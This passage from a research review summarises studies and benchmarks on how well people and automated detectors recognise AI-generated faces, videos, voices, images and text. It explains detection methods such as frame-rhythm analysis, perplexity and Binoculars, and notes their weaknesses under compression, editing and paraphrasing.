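Most other trials have used portraits from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, Nvidia programs from 2020 and 2021 that produce faces of people who don't exist. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) had 237 Americans judge 32 faces before training and 32 more after each of two sessions. One group studied flaws such as odd earrings and blotchy skin. Another saw real faces followed by a synthetic face that combined their features, and a third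 did both.

After one training session, people recognized 71% of the synthetic faces, up from 52%, but only 59% of the real ones, down from 64%. By these averages, d′ rose from 0.41 to 0.79, so people got better at telling the faces apart, but they also became more inclined to answer "fake". The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The second session lowered accuracy on real faces slightly further, mainly among people who studied only flaws. Among those in this group with above-average starting scores, it fell from 76% to 62% and then to 54%. In the group that saw real faces alongside synthetic ones, it fell only from 78% to 72% and stayed there. Chen and colleagues suggest that lessons without real faces teach people to see flaws everywhere. People's confidence in their judgments of real faces stayed at about 80% throughout, even as their accuracy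 fell.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary people with super-recognizers, who have an exceptional ability to recognize faces. Without training, ordinary people identified only 31% of the StyleGAN3 faces as synthetic. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell synthetic faces from real ones, was below zero because the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Another group of ordinary people identified 51% after a five-minute lesson, with feedback, on the flaws in synthetic faces. Super-recognizers identified 41% without training and 64% with it.

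Part of that improvement was a change in response bias, because untrained people had leaned toward answering "real". Gray and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which people saw a real and a synthetic face together and had to pick the synthetic one, so a general suspicion of faces could not help them. Trained ordinary people chose correctly 48% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 42% for untrained ones. Trained super-recognizers reached 64%, compared with 54% without training. The researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

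### Overall impressions instead of flaws

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to notice six qualities of a face that don't depend on visible mistakes: how distinctive, memorable, well proportioned, symmetrical, attractive and expressive it is. According to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, generators learn patterns that many faces share, so the faces they produce are closer to average. These faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, but less expressive and harder to remember.

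All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers ruled out practice as the cause by testing another group twice without training. A Canadian team repeated the experiment online, and MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour of training.

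If training nearly doubles people's accuracy, they cannot have started much above 50%. Dawel explains in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real person. These features actually suggest a synthetic face, so a short lesson that corrects the mistake can produce a large gain.

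Dawel and colleagues suggest that these clues may outlast visible mistakes because they come from the way generators work. That is plausible, but someone making a fake profile could ask a generator for a plain, lopsided face, and a retouched photograph of a real person may look suspiciously perfect. The method also applies only to faces, so it would not help with a picture of a collapsed bridge.

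### Whether the skill lasts

A lesson can lose its value because people forget it or because generators stop making the mistakes it describes. Few trials tested people again later. In the first study by Geissler and colleagues, the hints with example pictures improved performance on fakes by 13 points, but two weeks later the gain was 4.9 points and no longer statistically significant. In the second study, the gain shrank from 12.6 to 8.6 points and was still significant. Together, these results suggest that roughly half the gain lasts two weeks.

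The most encouraging result on retention comes from a short training program called DISCERN-AI. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, by Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham, describes four experiments testing the program with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that the training still worked 20 days later. Kamali and colleagues and Gray and colleagues did not test retention, and Dawel's team is still trying to make the benefits last.

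Several familiar flaws have already become rare in faces from the best generators. Scientific American lists an uncanny sheen, impossibly smooth skin, eyes that don't make sense and a third ear, and adds that a software update or a different prompt can remove such clues. Trials with morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport, suggest that training may stop helping once obvious flaws are gone. In one trial described by Gray and colleagues, training helped because blurred hair and jawlines remained in the pictures. In another, the researchers removed these faults and trained people on subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no detectable effect.

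None of these trials trained people on images from one generation of software and tested them on images from a later one. Chen and colleagues came closest, training people only on StyleGAN3 faces but also testing them on cleaner StyleGAN2 faces. They concluded that the skill carried over poorly, because people caught far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces. But that gap existed before the training. After one session, detection rose from 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2 faces and from 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 faces. d′, which corrects for people's greater readiness to call any face fake, rose by about 0.4 for both kinds, so the lesson helped about equally with faces from a generator it had not covered. However, StyleGAN2 is older than StyleGAN3 and closely related to it.

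Modern generators are quite different from StyleGAN, and even the analysts' lesson and test used images from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. The same lessons would therefore probably produce smaller gains with the best generators of late 2026. Geissler and colleagues point out that teachers can update a short lesson more easily than engineers can retrain a detector. But everyone who took the old lesson would also need the new one, and people who remember only the old one may treat a normal hand as proof that a picture is real.

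These trials also did not measure whether people who learn to inspect images become less likely to look up where an image came from. Geissler and colleagues asked participants whether they had searched for any of the images online, and counted a yes as a failed honesty check. This makes sense in a test of visual skill, but it meant treating source checking as cheating.

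## Benchmark tests of image, audio and video detectors

Better generators make fewer of the mistakes people are taught to spot, but they may still leave imperceptible traces, which detectors look for.

### How a detector learns

Developers train most detectors of images, audio and video on labeled examples, adjusting a neural network until its scores separate authentic items from synthetic ones. Many start with a network already trained to recognize what pictures contain and adjust only part of it. Scores often run from 0 to 1, with a default cutoff of 0.5. For a video, the detector typically scores several frames and averages the scores.

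Developers don't specify which features the network should use, so it learns whatever separates the synthetic images from the photographs. That can be an accident of how the developers collected the images. If the synthetic images are all in one file format and the photographs in another, the network may learn only to distinguish the formats.

A detector should learn traces that come from the way generators work. *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trace. Most video generators save computing power by working on compressed video, in which each unit represents several consecutive frames, usually four. A decoder then expands each unit into frames, and it renders some positions in the group slightly better than others. The fine detail therefore gets better and worse in a repeating cycle, usually every four frames, too subtly for viewers to notice. Real videos don't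 have this cycle because a camera records each frame separately.

To find the rhythm, Sun and colleagues compress and rebuild a clip with publicly available software from the video generator Wan 2.1, starting at the first frame, then at the second, and so on for 24 starting points. The rebuilt frames of a generated clip are most accurate when the starting point lines up with the generator's frame groups, so the error rises and falls every four steps. For a real clip, the error stays nearly flat. The test needs no training examples. Its AUROC was 99.5% for Wan 2.1 and 90.4% for OpenAI's Sora.

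The test works less well on generators with a different design. Its AUROC was only 52.0% for one version of LTX, which groups eight frames, and 30.7%, worse than guessing, for Gen-2. Detectors trained on examples have the same problem, because a new generator may not leave the traces they learned to detect.

Compression and shrinking also weaken detectors. When Sun and colleagues shrank Sora's clips to a height of 256 pixels, the AUROC was 72%. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the images that the combined detector misclassified had a median file size of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for those it classified correctly. Three of the detector's five components rely on fine detail, which compression removes.

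Social media platforms compress most of what people post. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, simulated what happens to generated videos as people share them. Chatbot-like models specially trained to detect generated videos caught 46.0% of the fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after it.

Sun and colleagues made training pairs by running real videos through a generator's decoder and then compressing the original and the copy in the same way. The two differ only in the decoder's traces, so a detector cannot learn to tell them apart by file format or compression.

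### Fakes that had already spread

A deepfake is a realistic picture or recording, usually of a person, made or altered with AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave an early warning that detectors fail on deepfakes in circulation. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Social media users, or users of a free checking service popular with journalists, flagged each item as suspicious in 2024, so even the authentic items are hard to classify.

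Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium, retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them again on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models. The table gives AUROCs, with averages in the first two columns.

| Medium | Open-source, on their original tests | Open-source, on the 2024 items | Best open-source after retraining | Best commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
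| Video | 93% | 55% | 82% | 79% |
| Audio | 100% | 51% | 92% | 93% |
| Images | 97% | 54% | 73% | 90% |

The paper reports relative drops in performance of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though its own results give about 41% for video. The open-source detectors performed close to chance on all three media. Retraining recovered most of the loss for audio and video, so outdated training data probably caused much of the problem.

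Retrained detectors were still about 18% less accurate on audio with background music, which deceivers often add, and 7% less accurate on languages other than English. They also made many errors on videos in which only some of the faces were fake.

The labels came largely from source checking. Seven people looked for the original of each item with reverse image searches, traced quotations and read reports by fact-checkers. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with fewer than 10% of those, so Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts can reach an accuracy of at least 90%, which no commercial tool reached. The commercial tools' measured accuracy on audio is probably somewhat too high, because when the team could not settle a case from sources, it labeled the recording fake only if two commercial detectors agreed.

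*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos, mostly from the United States, that had spread on social media since 2018. The collection has 232 images (200 fake) and 173 videos (141 fake). The tools included commercial detectors and chatbots that can examine pictures. The table shows the range of AUROCs in each group.

| Type of tool | Images | Videos |
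|---|---|---|
| 12 academic detectors | 49–75% | 55–74% |
| 3 detectors from a US government program | 30–57% | 51–66% |
| Commercial detectors (9 for images, 3 for videos) | 39–96% | 45–78% |
| 4 paid chatbots | 65–97% | 72–85% |
| 6 free chatbots | 54–74% | 27–52% |

The paid chatbots did much better than the free ones, averaging 86% on images and 79% on videos, against 61% and 40%. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models get more frequent updates and can look things up online. If so, part of their advantage comes from checking sources rather than detecting traces. Paid tools were not all good, though, since the commercial detectors included some of the best image tools and one of the worst.

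Accuracy leads to a different conclusion, because most of the items are fake. A program that always answers "fake" would correctly label about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four of the nine commercial detectors tested on images were more accurate than this, but none of the three tested on videos were.

Hive Moderation, for example, had the best AUROC of the three on videos, at 78%, but an accuracy of only 45%. It missed 93 of the 141 fakes and accepted 29 of the 32 real videos, so its cutoff for calling a video fake was far too high for this collection. Lin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a tendency to call real videos fake, but their figures imply the opposite.

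The test included only 32 real images and 32 real videos, too few to give a reliable measure of false alarms. Reality Defender had the highest accuracy on images, 93.5%, but the published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of the 32 real ones. Lin and colleagues also counted memes, cartoons and ordinary photo editing as "fake", so a detector that flagged only AI-made images could lose points for correct answers.

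### DF26: seven new video generators

Both of those collections mix many kinds of fakes, so it is hard to tell why a detector fails. *DF26*, which Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues released in September 2026, is a more controlled test. It has 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at an official event or in a studio, and 2,420 synthetic clips from seven generators.

Shykula and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 describe each real clip, then gave the description to four commercial generators (Grok Imagine 1.0, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6) and three open-source ones (HunyuanVideo 1.5, LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2). The open-source generators also made a second version that began with the first frame of the real clip. The commercial generators made no clips of official statements because of restrictions on the platform the researchers used.

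They then tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with altered faces. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on an older type of test made up of swapped and animated faces. All nine scored lower on DF26, by 18 to 45 percentage points. GenD-PE, the best on DF26, fell from 89.9% to 69.7%, and DFD-FCG, the best on the older test, fell from 94.3% to 49.8%.

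Detection performance varies widely between generators, which the averages don't show. A detector called PwTF-DVD had an AUROC of 92.9% on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text descriptions, but 26.7% on clips from Veo 3.1, which it usually rated as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its scores would improve its results on Veo but make them very poor on Wan, and someone checking a clip seldom knows which generator made it.

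To find out how much of the problem came from old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on scenes of official statements from one open-source generator and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. The table shows the AUROC for each commercial generator and the average over all generators.

| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
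| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's scores above 93% for three commercial generators it had never seen, so those generators apparently share some traces with HunyuanVideo. The score for Kling did not improve, and training on LTX made the results worse on average. Developers can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by training on new examples, but they cannot predict which generators will benefit without testing each one.

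Differences between the files could account for some of the gains. The real clips use about four times as much data per second as the HunyuanVideo clips, so the detector could have learned to associate low data rates with fakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wan 2.6 clips have even higher data rates than real ones and the detector still recognized them as fake.

### People and detectors on the same clips

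Shykula and colleagues also showed clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, in 232 sessions. In each session, a participant judged 30 silent five-second clips, 15 of them fake, and could replay each one up to ten times. The clips came from DF26 and two older collections. Participants recognized 52.6% of the fakes from DF26, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% from the older collections. They correctly accepted 76.0% of the real DF26 clips, about the same as for the older collections.

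To compare people with detectors, we can convert these results to an AUROC. Participants called 24% of the real clips fake, so d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.24) ≈ 0.77. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for real and fake clips, this d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%. People did about as well as the best of the nine detectors, which scored 69.7%. Participants' cutoff c was 0.32, meaning they leaned toward answering "real".

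The comparison is rough because one pair of percentages cannot show whether the two curves have equal width, and the conversion treats many people with different cutoffs as a single judge. The published counts for individual generators also give 51.1% correct on fakes instead of 52.6%, which would lower the AUROC to about 70%. The participants knew they were looking for fakes but had no sound or context. The detectors had been trained on old data, and retraining one raised its average to 82%.

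People and detectors also made mistakes on different clips. The next table shows people's results for several generators, converted to AUROCs in the same way, alongside the AUROCs of three detectors.

| Generator | Fakes that people caught | People, converted | GenD-PE | PwTF-DVD | DFD-HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, from a real first frame | 25.2% | 51% | 81.5% | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Wan 2.2, from a real first frame | 33.6% | 58% | 66.1% | 87.7% | 73.1% |
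| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 68% | 76.6% | 26.7% | 49.9% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 74% | 71.0% | 60.4% | 72.1% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 84% | 88.3% | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 84% | 66.5% | 34.5% | 43.9% |

People called the LTX clips fake about as often as they called real clips fake, so they probably couldn't see a difference. The three detectors scored 80% to 84% on the same clips. People did well on Grok Imagine clips, while two of these detectors did worse than chance. People and detectors might therefore do better together on such clips. Each human result rests on only 107 to 132 answers, but the gap between people's results on LTX and Grok is far too large to be luck.

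### War, disasters and newer video detectors

DF26 contains only clips of people speaking. Liang and colleagues built a larger test from 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters and accidents. They used nine generators to continue each clip from its first frame and a description, as a deceiver might do with a news photograph, and this produced 16,056 fakes.

Seven detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier tests. On the new test, their average AUROC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. With cutoffs set to flag 5% of real clips, they caught an average of 3% to 7.5% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

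Human reviewers recognized 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from commercial ones. Liang and colleagues then tested the detectors on the 633 fakes that had fooled all five reviewers. The seven detectors had an average AUROC of 47.5% on these clips, but they were already close to chance on the others. The results for the chatbot Gemini 3.1 Pro are more informative. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on fake items, was 63% on the full test but 55% with the clips that had fooled every reviewer. A chatbot that judges a video partly by how plausible it looks may be fooled by some of the same fakes as people.

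By November 2026, detectors had improved on DF26. Sun and colleagues retrained 15 existing detectors on 14,000 generated clips and 14,000 real ones, and the best reached an AUROC of 70.4%. Their frame-rhythm test, which needs no training, reached 76.2%. They also built a detector, CaDet, which reached 78.5% alone and 85.2% with the rhythm test, well above the 71% estimated for the students, who had no training.

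Regular retraining also helps. BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, runs a continuing competition in which some participants supply fakes from new generators and others submit detectors to catch them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), the company compared successive versions of its detector on generators that were missing from the oldest version's training data. AUROC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video.

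Miyachi and Uys report an AUROC of 91.5% for images and 82.2% for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly higher than the best commercial tools from 2024. The comparison favors the newer detector, which dates from April 2026 and was tested on fakes about two years old. It caught only 24% of the fake videos at a 1% false positive rate. If CaDet's scores follow bell curves of equal width, then with its AUROC of 85.2% on DF26 it would catch about 20% of fakes at that false positive rate.

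### Voices

Detectors do better on audio than on images or video, at least on clean recordings. In October 2026, two detectors from the company Neural Defend shared first place on Podonos's leaderboard of commercial tools. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), they made three errors in 4,524 files, an accuracy of 99.93%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

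People are much worse than automated detectors at telling real voices from fake ones, and they have become worse at recognizing real voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a 2021 study with a newer one in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments. Accuracy on fake voices hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

The newer fake voices were probably harder to tell from real speech, since d′, which measures how well listeners distinguish the two, fell from 1.21 to 0.92. The paper concludes that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake voices and have simply become more suspicious. But greater suspicion alone would also have led listeners to catch more fakes, about 80% by the bell-curve formula, and would not have lowered d′.

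A machine detector in the same study was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% in 2021. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer types of voice generator, one of which builds speech piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. People also had trouble with this type (65.9% accuracy) and did worst on voices from commercial services (61.3%).

Results are far worse on recordings from social media. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's cutoff is set so that it misses fakes and wrongly flags real recordings at the same rate. Chance is 50%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites a test in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on social media deepfakes in 14 languages. In another test, which used recordings played through loudspeakers and recorded again, the rates were 38% to 56%. These were not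 the leaderboard's detectors, so the tests do not show how well the best commercial tools would do on the same recordings.

Test sets also lag behind the generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that three widely used collections, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contained no voices from newer programs such as Dia2 and Maya1. Most research uses calm, read-aloud speech, while the newer programs can also generate laughs, sighs and whispers.

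### Images that people used as evidence

Image detection looks nearly solved on standard tests. *HEDGE* (2026) describes a combination of detectors that averaged 98.3% balanced accuracy on five such tests, and compressing or resizing the images barely changed its accuracy.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WildAIGC-Bench* from images that had actually circulated, most alongside claims about public events. They collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media, and added 638 real photographs of similar subjects. People confirmed every label using evidence such as the original photograph or a statement from the creator.

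Ten image detectors caught between 16% and 38% of the fakes, and each scored below its own average on eight earlier tests. One detector's balanced accuracy fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors and chatbots answered "real".

Detectors that judge a whole image can miss small edits. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Nearly all of the picture was authentic, so such a detector had little to find.

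General-purpose chatbots did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 79.2%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If 2% of images were synthetic, about 44% of the images it flagged would be fake. None of the eight chatbots was among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may catch more.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial detectors, chatbots and open-source detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. The typical commercial detector did best, followed by the typical chatbot, though some open-source detectors were as good as the best chatbots. Several tools ranked the images well by how likely they were to be fake but gave poor verdicts at their default cutoff, as Hive did on political videos. A buyer who can test a tool on familiar material could fix this by changing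 the cutoff, but an ordinary user sees only the verdict.

Chatbots can also use information from outside the image. Yu and colleagues showed them an AI-made picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, judged it fake partly because the sign had survived the fire, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged it real because the light and terrain looked right.

The text around a picture also affects detection. Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the fakes both as whole posts and cropped to the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61.9% of them with the post and 34.1% without it, and Gemini's rate fell from 77.8% to 60.3%. Most of the specialized image detectors, which look only for traces in the image, did better after the cropping. On these images, much of the chatbots' success came from captions, watermarks and other clues that a careful reader could also have used.

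## Benchmark tests of text detectors

Copying a text leaves it intact, whereas each repost of a picture can erase some of the traces a detector needs. But a text contains much less data than a picture, and anyone can reword it. Text detectors either measure how predictable the words are or learn from examples. The newest chatbots can now detect AI-written text without special training.

### Measuring predictability

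A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a detector can run a model over a finished text and record how probable each token was. The usual summary is perplexity, whose logarithm is

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where L is the number of tokens. Language models mostly pick probable words, so a low value suggests a machine.

Suppose a text begins "After the storm, the" and continues "city closed the bridge". A model gives the four new words probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −1.61, −0.69 and −2.30, so the log-perplexity, the negative of their average, is 1.73. If the text instead continues "city surrendered the bridge", with probabilities of 0.10, 0.001, 0.25 and 0.02, the log-perplexity rises to 3.63, mostly because "surrendered" is so unlikely. A detector with a cutoff of 2.5 would label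 the first text machine-written and the second human-written.

An unusual prompt can defeat this method. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector that doesn't know the prompt finds the combination improbable and takes the passage for human work. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models:

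B = log PPL / log X-PPL.

The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how improbable the second model's next-word predictions are according to the first model. It estimates how surprising machine text on the same subject would be. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, which is high even for human writing, but its score was 0.73, so the denominator must have been about 3.0. The passage was less surprising than expected for its subject, and Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written because its score was below the cutoff of 0.901. With an ordinary subject and a denominator of 2.1, the same log-perplexity would give a score of 1.05, which Binoculars would classify as human.

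Binoculars also flags human texts that language models have memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the cutoff.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which describes a quicker variant, sums up the method in three steps:

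1. Perturb. Another model replaces two-word stretches until about 15% of the words have changed, and repeats this to make up to 100 versions.
2. Score. The language model under suspicion calculates the log-probability of the original and of each version.
3. Compare. The detector subtracts the average for the altered versions from the figure for the original: d = log p(original) − average log p(altered).

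A model has already chosen wording that it rates as probable, so almost any change lowers the probability. If the original scores −300 and the altered versions average −320, the difference, d, is 20. Changes to human writing raise the probability about as often as they lower it, so d stays near zero. The method reached an AUROC of 95% on fake news from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this kind. But it works best when it scores a text with the model that wrote it, and a checker seldom knows which model that was.

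### Learning from examples

Developers train text classifiers much as they train image detectors, usually starting with a small language model. They collect human writing from before chatbots existed and have a language model write a text on the same topic and of similar length for each piece. Without this pairing, the classifier might learn to distinguish topics instead of human and AI writing. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the company Pangram also uses "hard-negative mining", which means training on human texts that the detector is likely to misjudge.

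Text classifiers can also learn accidental patterns in their training data. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained one on Czech texts, and it correctly labeled 71.6% of essays by native-speaking children as human-written. Many of those essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42.4%. The classifier had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing.

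Chatbots used to be poor at detecting AI-written text, but they have improved. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models with the same short instructions, one document at a time and no web access. Accuracy in judging who wrote the wording rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### From RAID to current models

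*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that made fixed false-positive rates common. It tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 models. It set each detector's cutoff so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then counted how many machine texts the detector caught. The table shows results for four of the detectors on text that nobody had tried to disguise.

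| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, raw model | Mistral, chat version | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 96% | 54% | 34% | 48% | 61% | 57% |
| Binoculars | 69% | 100% | 92% | 62% | 92% | 80% |
| GPTZero | 39% | 99% | 97% | 29% | 96% | 67% |
| Originality | 99% | 98% | 90% | 71% | 96% | 85% |

The RoBERTa classifier detected nearly all texts from the model whose output it was trained on and a third of GPT-4's texts. The other three detectors did much better on Mistral's chat version than on the base model, which supports the idea that training a model to follow instructions makes its writing easier to recognize. A repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to repeat words, lowered detection by up to 38 points.

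Default cutoffs can produce very high false-positive rates. *Who Writes What* (2025) cites RAID's figures for a cutoff of 0.5, at which GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts as AI-written and Binoculars flagged none.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and résumés, and had four newer models write counterparts. The next table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed when its false-positive rate was capped at 0.5% or 1%.

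| Detector | GPT-4.1, 0.5% cap | GPT-4.1, 1% cap | Claude Opus 4, 0.5% cap | Claude Opus 4, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| Originality | 7% | 4% | 23% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's detection rate fell from 100% to almost zero because it scored about 0.7% of the human passages as high as most AI passages. No cutoff could remove those false alarms without missing nearly all the AI text. For users who can accept a false alarm rate of 0.7%, it was an excellent detector.

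Desai and colleagues found even better results in the latest test, which used 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. If AI had written 1% of the texts on a platform, about 99% of the flags from a detector this accurate would be correct. One author works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, but independent tests have also found very few false alarms.

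Epoch AI tested detectors in 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers, all written before ChatGPT's release, and on texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote some texts from a prompt of a few words. For others, they read five passages by one of the writers and imitated that writer's style.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, simple prompt | AI texts missed, imitated style | Missed, imitated scientific style |
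|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Most benchmark texts come from simple prompts, so the 97% probably overstates how often a detector would catch a propagandist's posts written to sound like a particular community. Still, a detector that catches three quarters of the hardest texts and almost never flags human writing performs far better than the video detectors tested on DF26.

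### Short, edited and paraphrased texts

Social media posts are often shorter than the passages in these tests. Jabarian and Imas ran a separate test on passages of under 50 words. By their figures, Pangram missed about 2% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed about 14%. The highest false-positive rate on human passages in any genre was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. A trained classifier can therefore work with far less text than the detectors that Janga and Zhan studied.

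The short test was probably too easy, though. One published example is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write an offensive joke, which someone spreading misinformation would not post. Pangram missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's news passages and GPTZero missed 44%, but these percentages imply that there were only nine such passages, so they are weak evidence.

A detector's measured accuracy on mixed human and AI writing depends partly on how researchers define AI text. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas from its wording, and count the wording of any human text that has passed through a language model as AI, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram ignores edits below a certain amount. If someone asks a chatbot to correct a post and a detector flags it, one researcher could count the result as a true positive and another as a false positive.

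Detectors often flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero 65% after an older model had made extremely minor edits to them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and GPTZero 38% after light AI editing. In the same paper, tools for disguising AI text cut detection rates to below 4%, so scientists who followed the rules on editing were far more likely to be flagged than those who hid their use of AI.

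Some detectors now offer a "mixed" verdict, but it is less reliable than a plain "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI", but their false-positive rates were much higher when "mixed" also counted as a flag.

The evidence on disguised text conflicts. Jabarian and Imas also ran their AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool, and Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. The two studies used different kinds of text, rewriting methods and cutoffs. Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each detector and genre, which for Pangram on restaurant reviews was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study of abstracts used 0.5. Someone who relies on a default setting is likely to get the worse result.

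### Other languages

Most of these figures are for English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT largely failed on a test of 18 languages, especially on those with non-Latin scripts. The models behind them split words in such scripts into many fragments, which makes the probabilities unstable. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), another multilingual test, Binoculars' overall score fell by 14% when the researchers required a low false-positive rate.

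*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors that a school or newsroom in Kazakhstan could download for free. One detector flagged 81.4% of human passages as machine-written and had an AUROC of 29%, which means it usually rated human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. With a cutoff set on Kazakh text, methods based on predictability wrongly flagged only about 1% of human passages, but they missed much of the machine text.

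Commercial tools may do better in languages with more data. Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme on Czech, where it missed 4% of texts by GPT-4o but 35% of those by Meta's Llama.

### Bias against groups of writers

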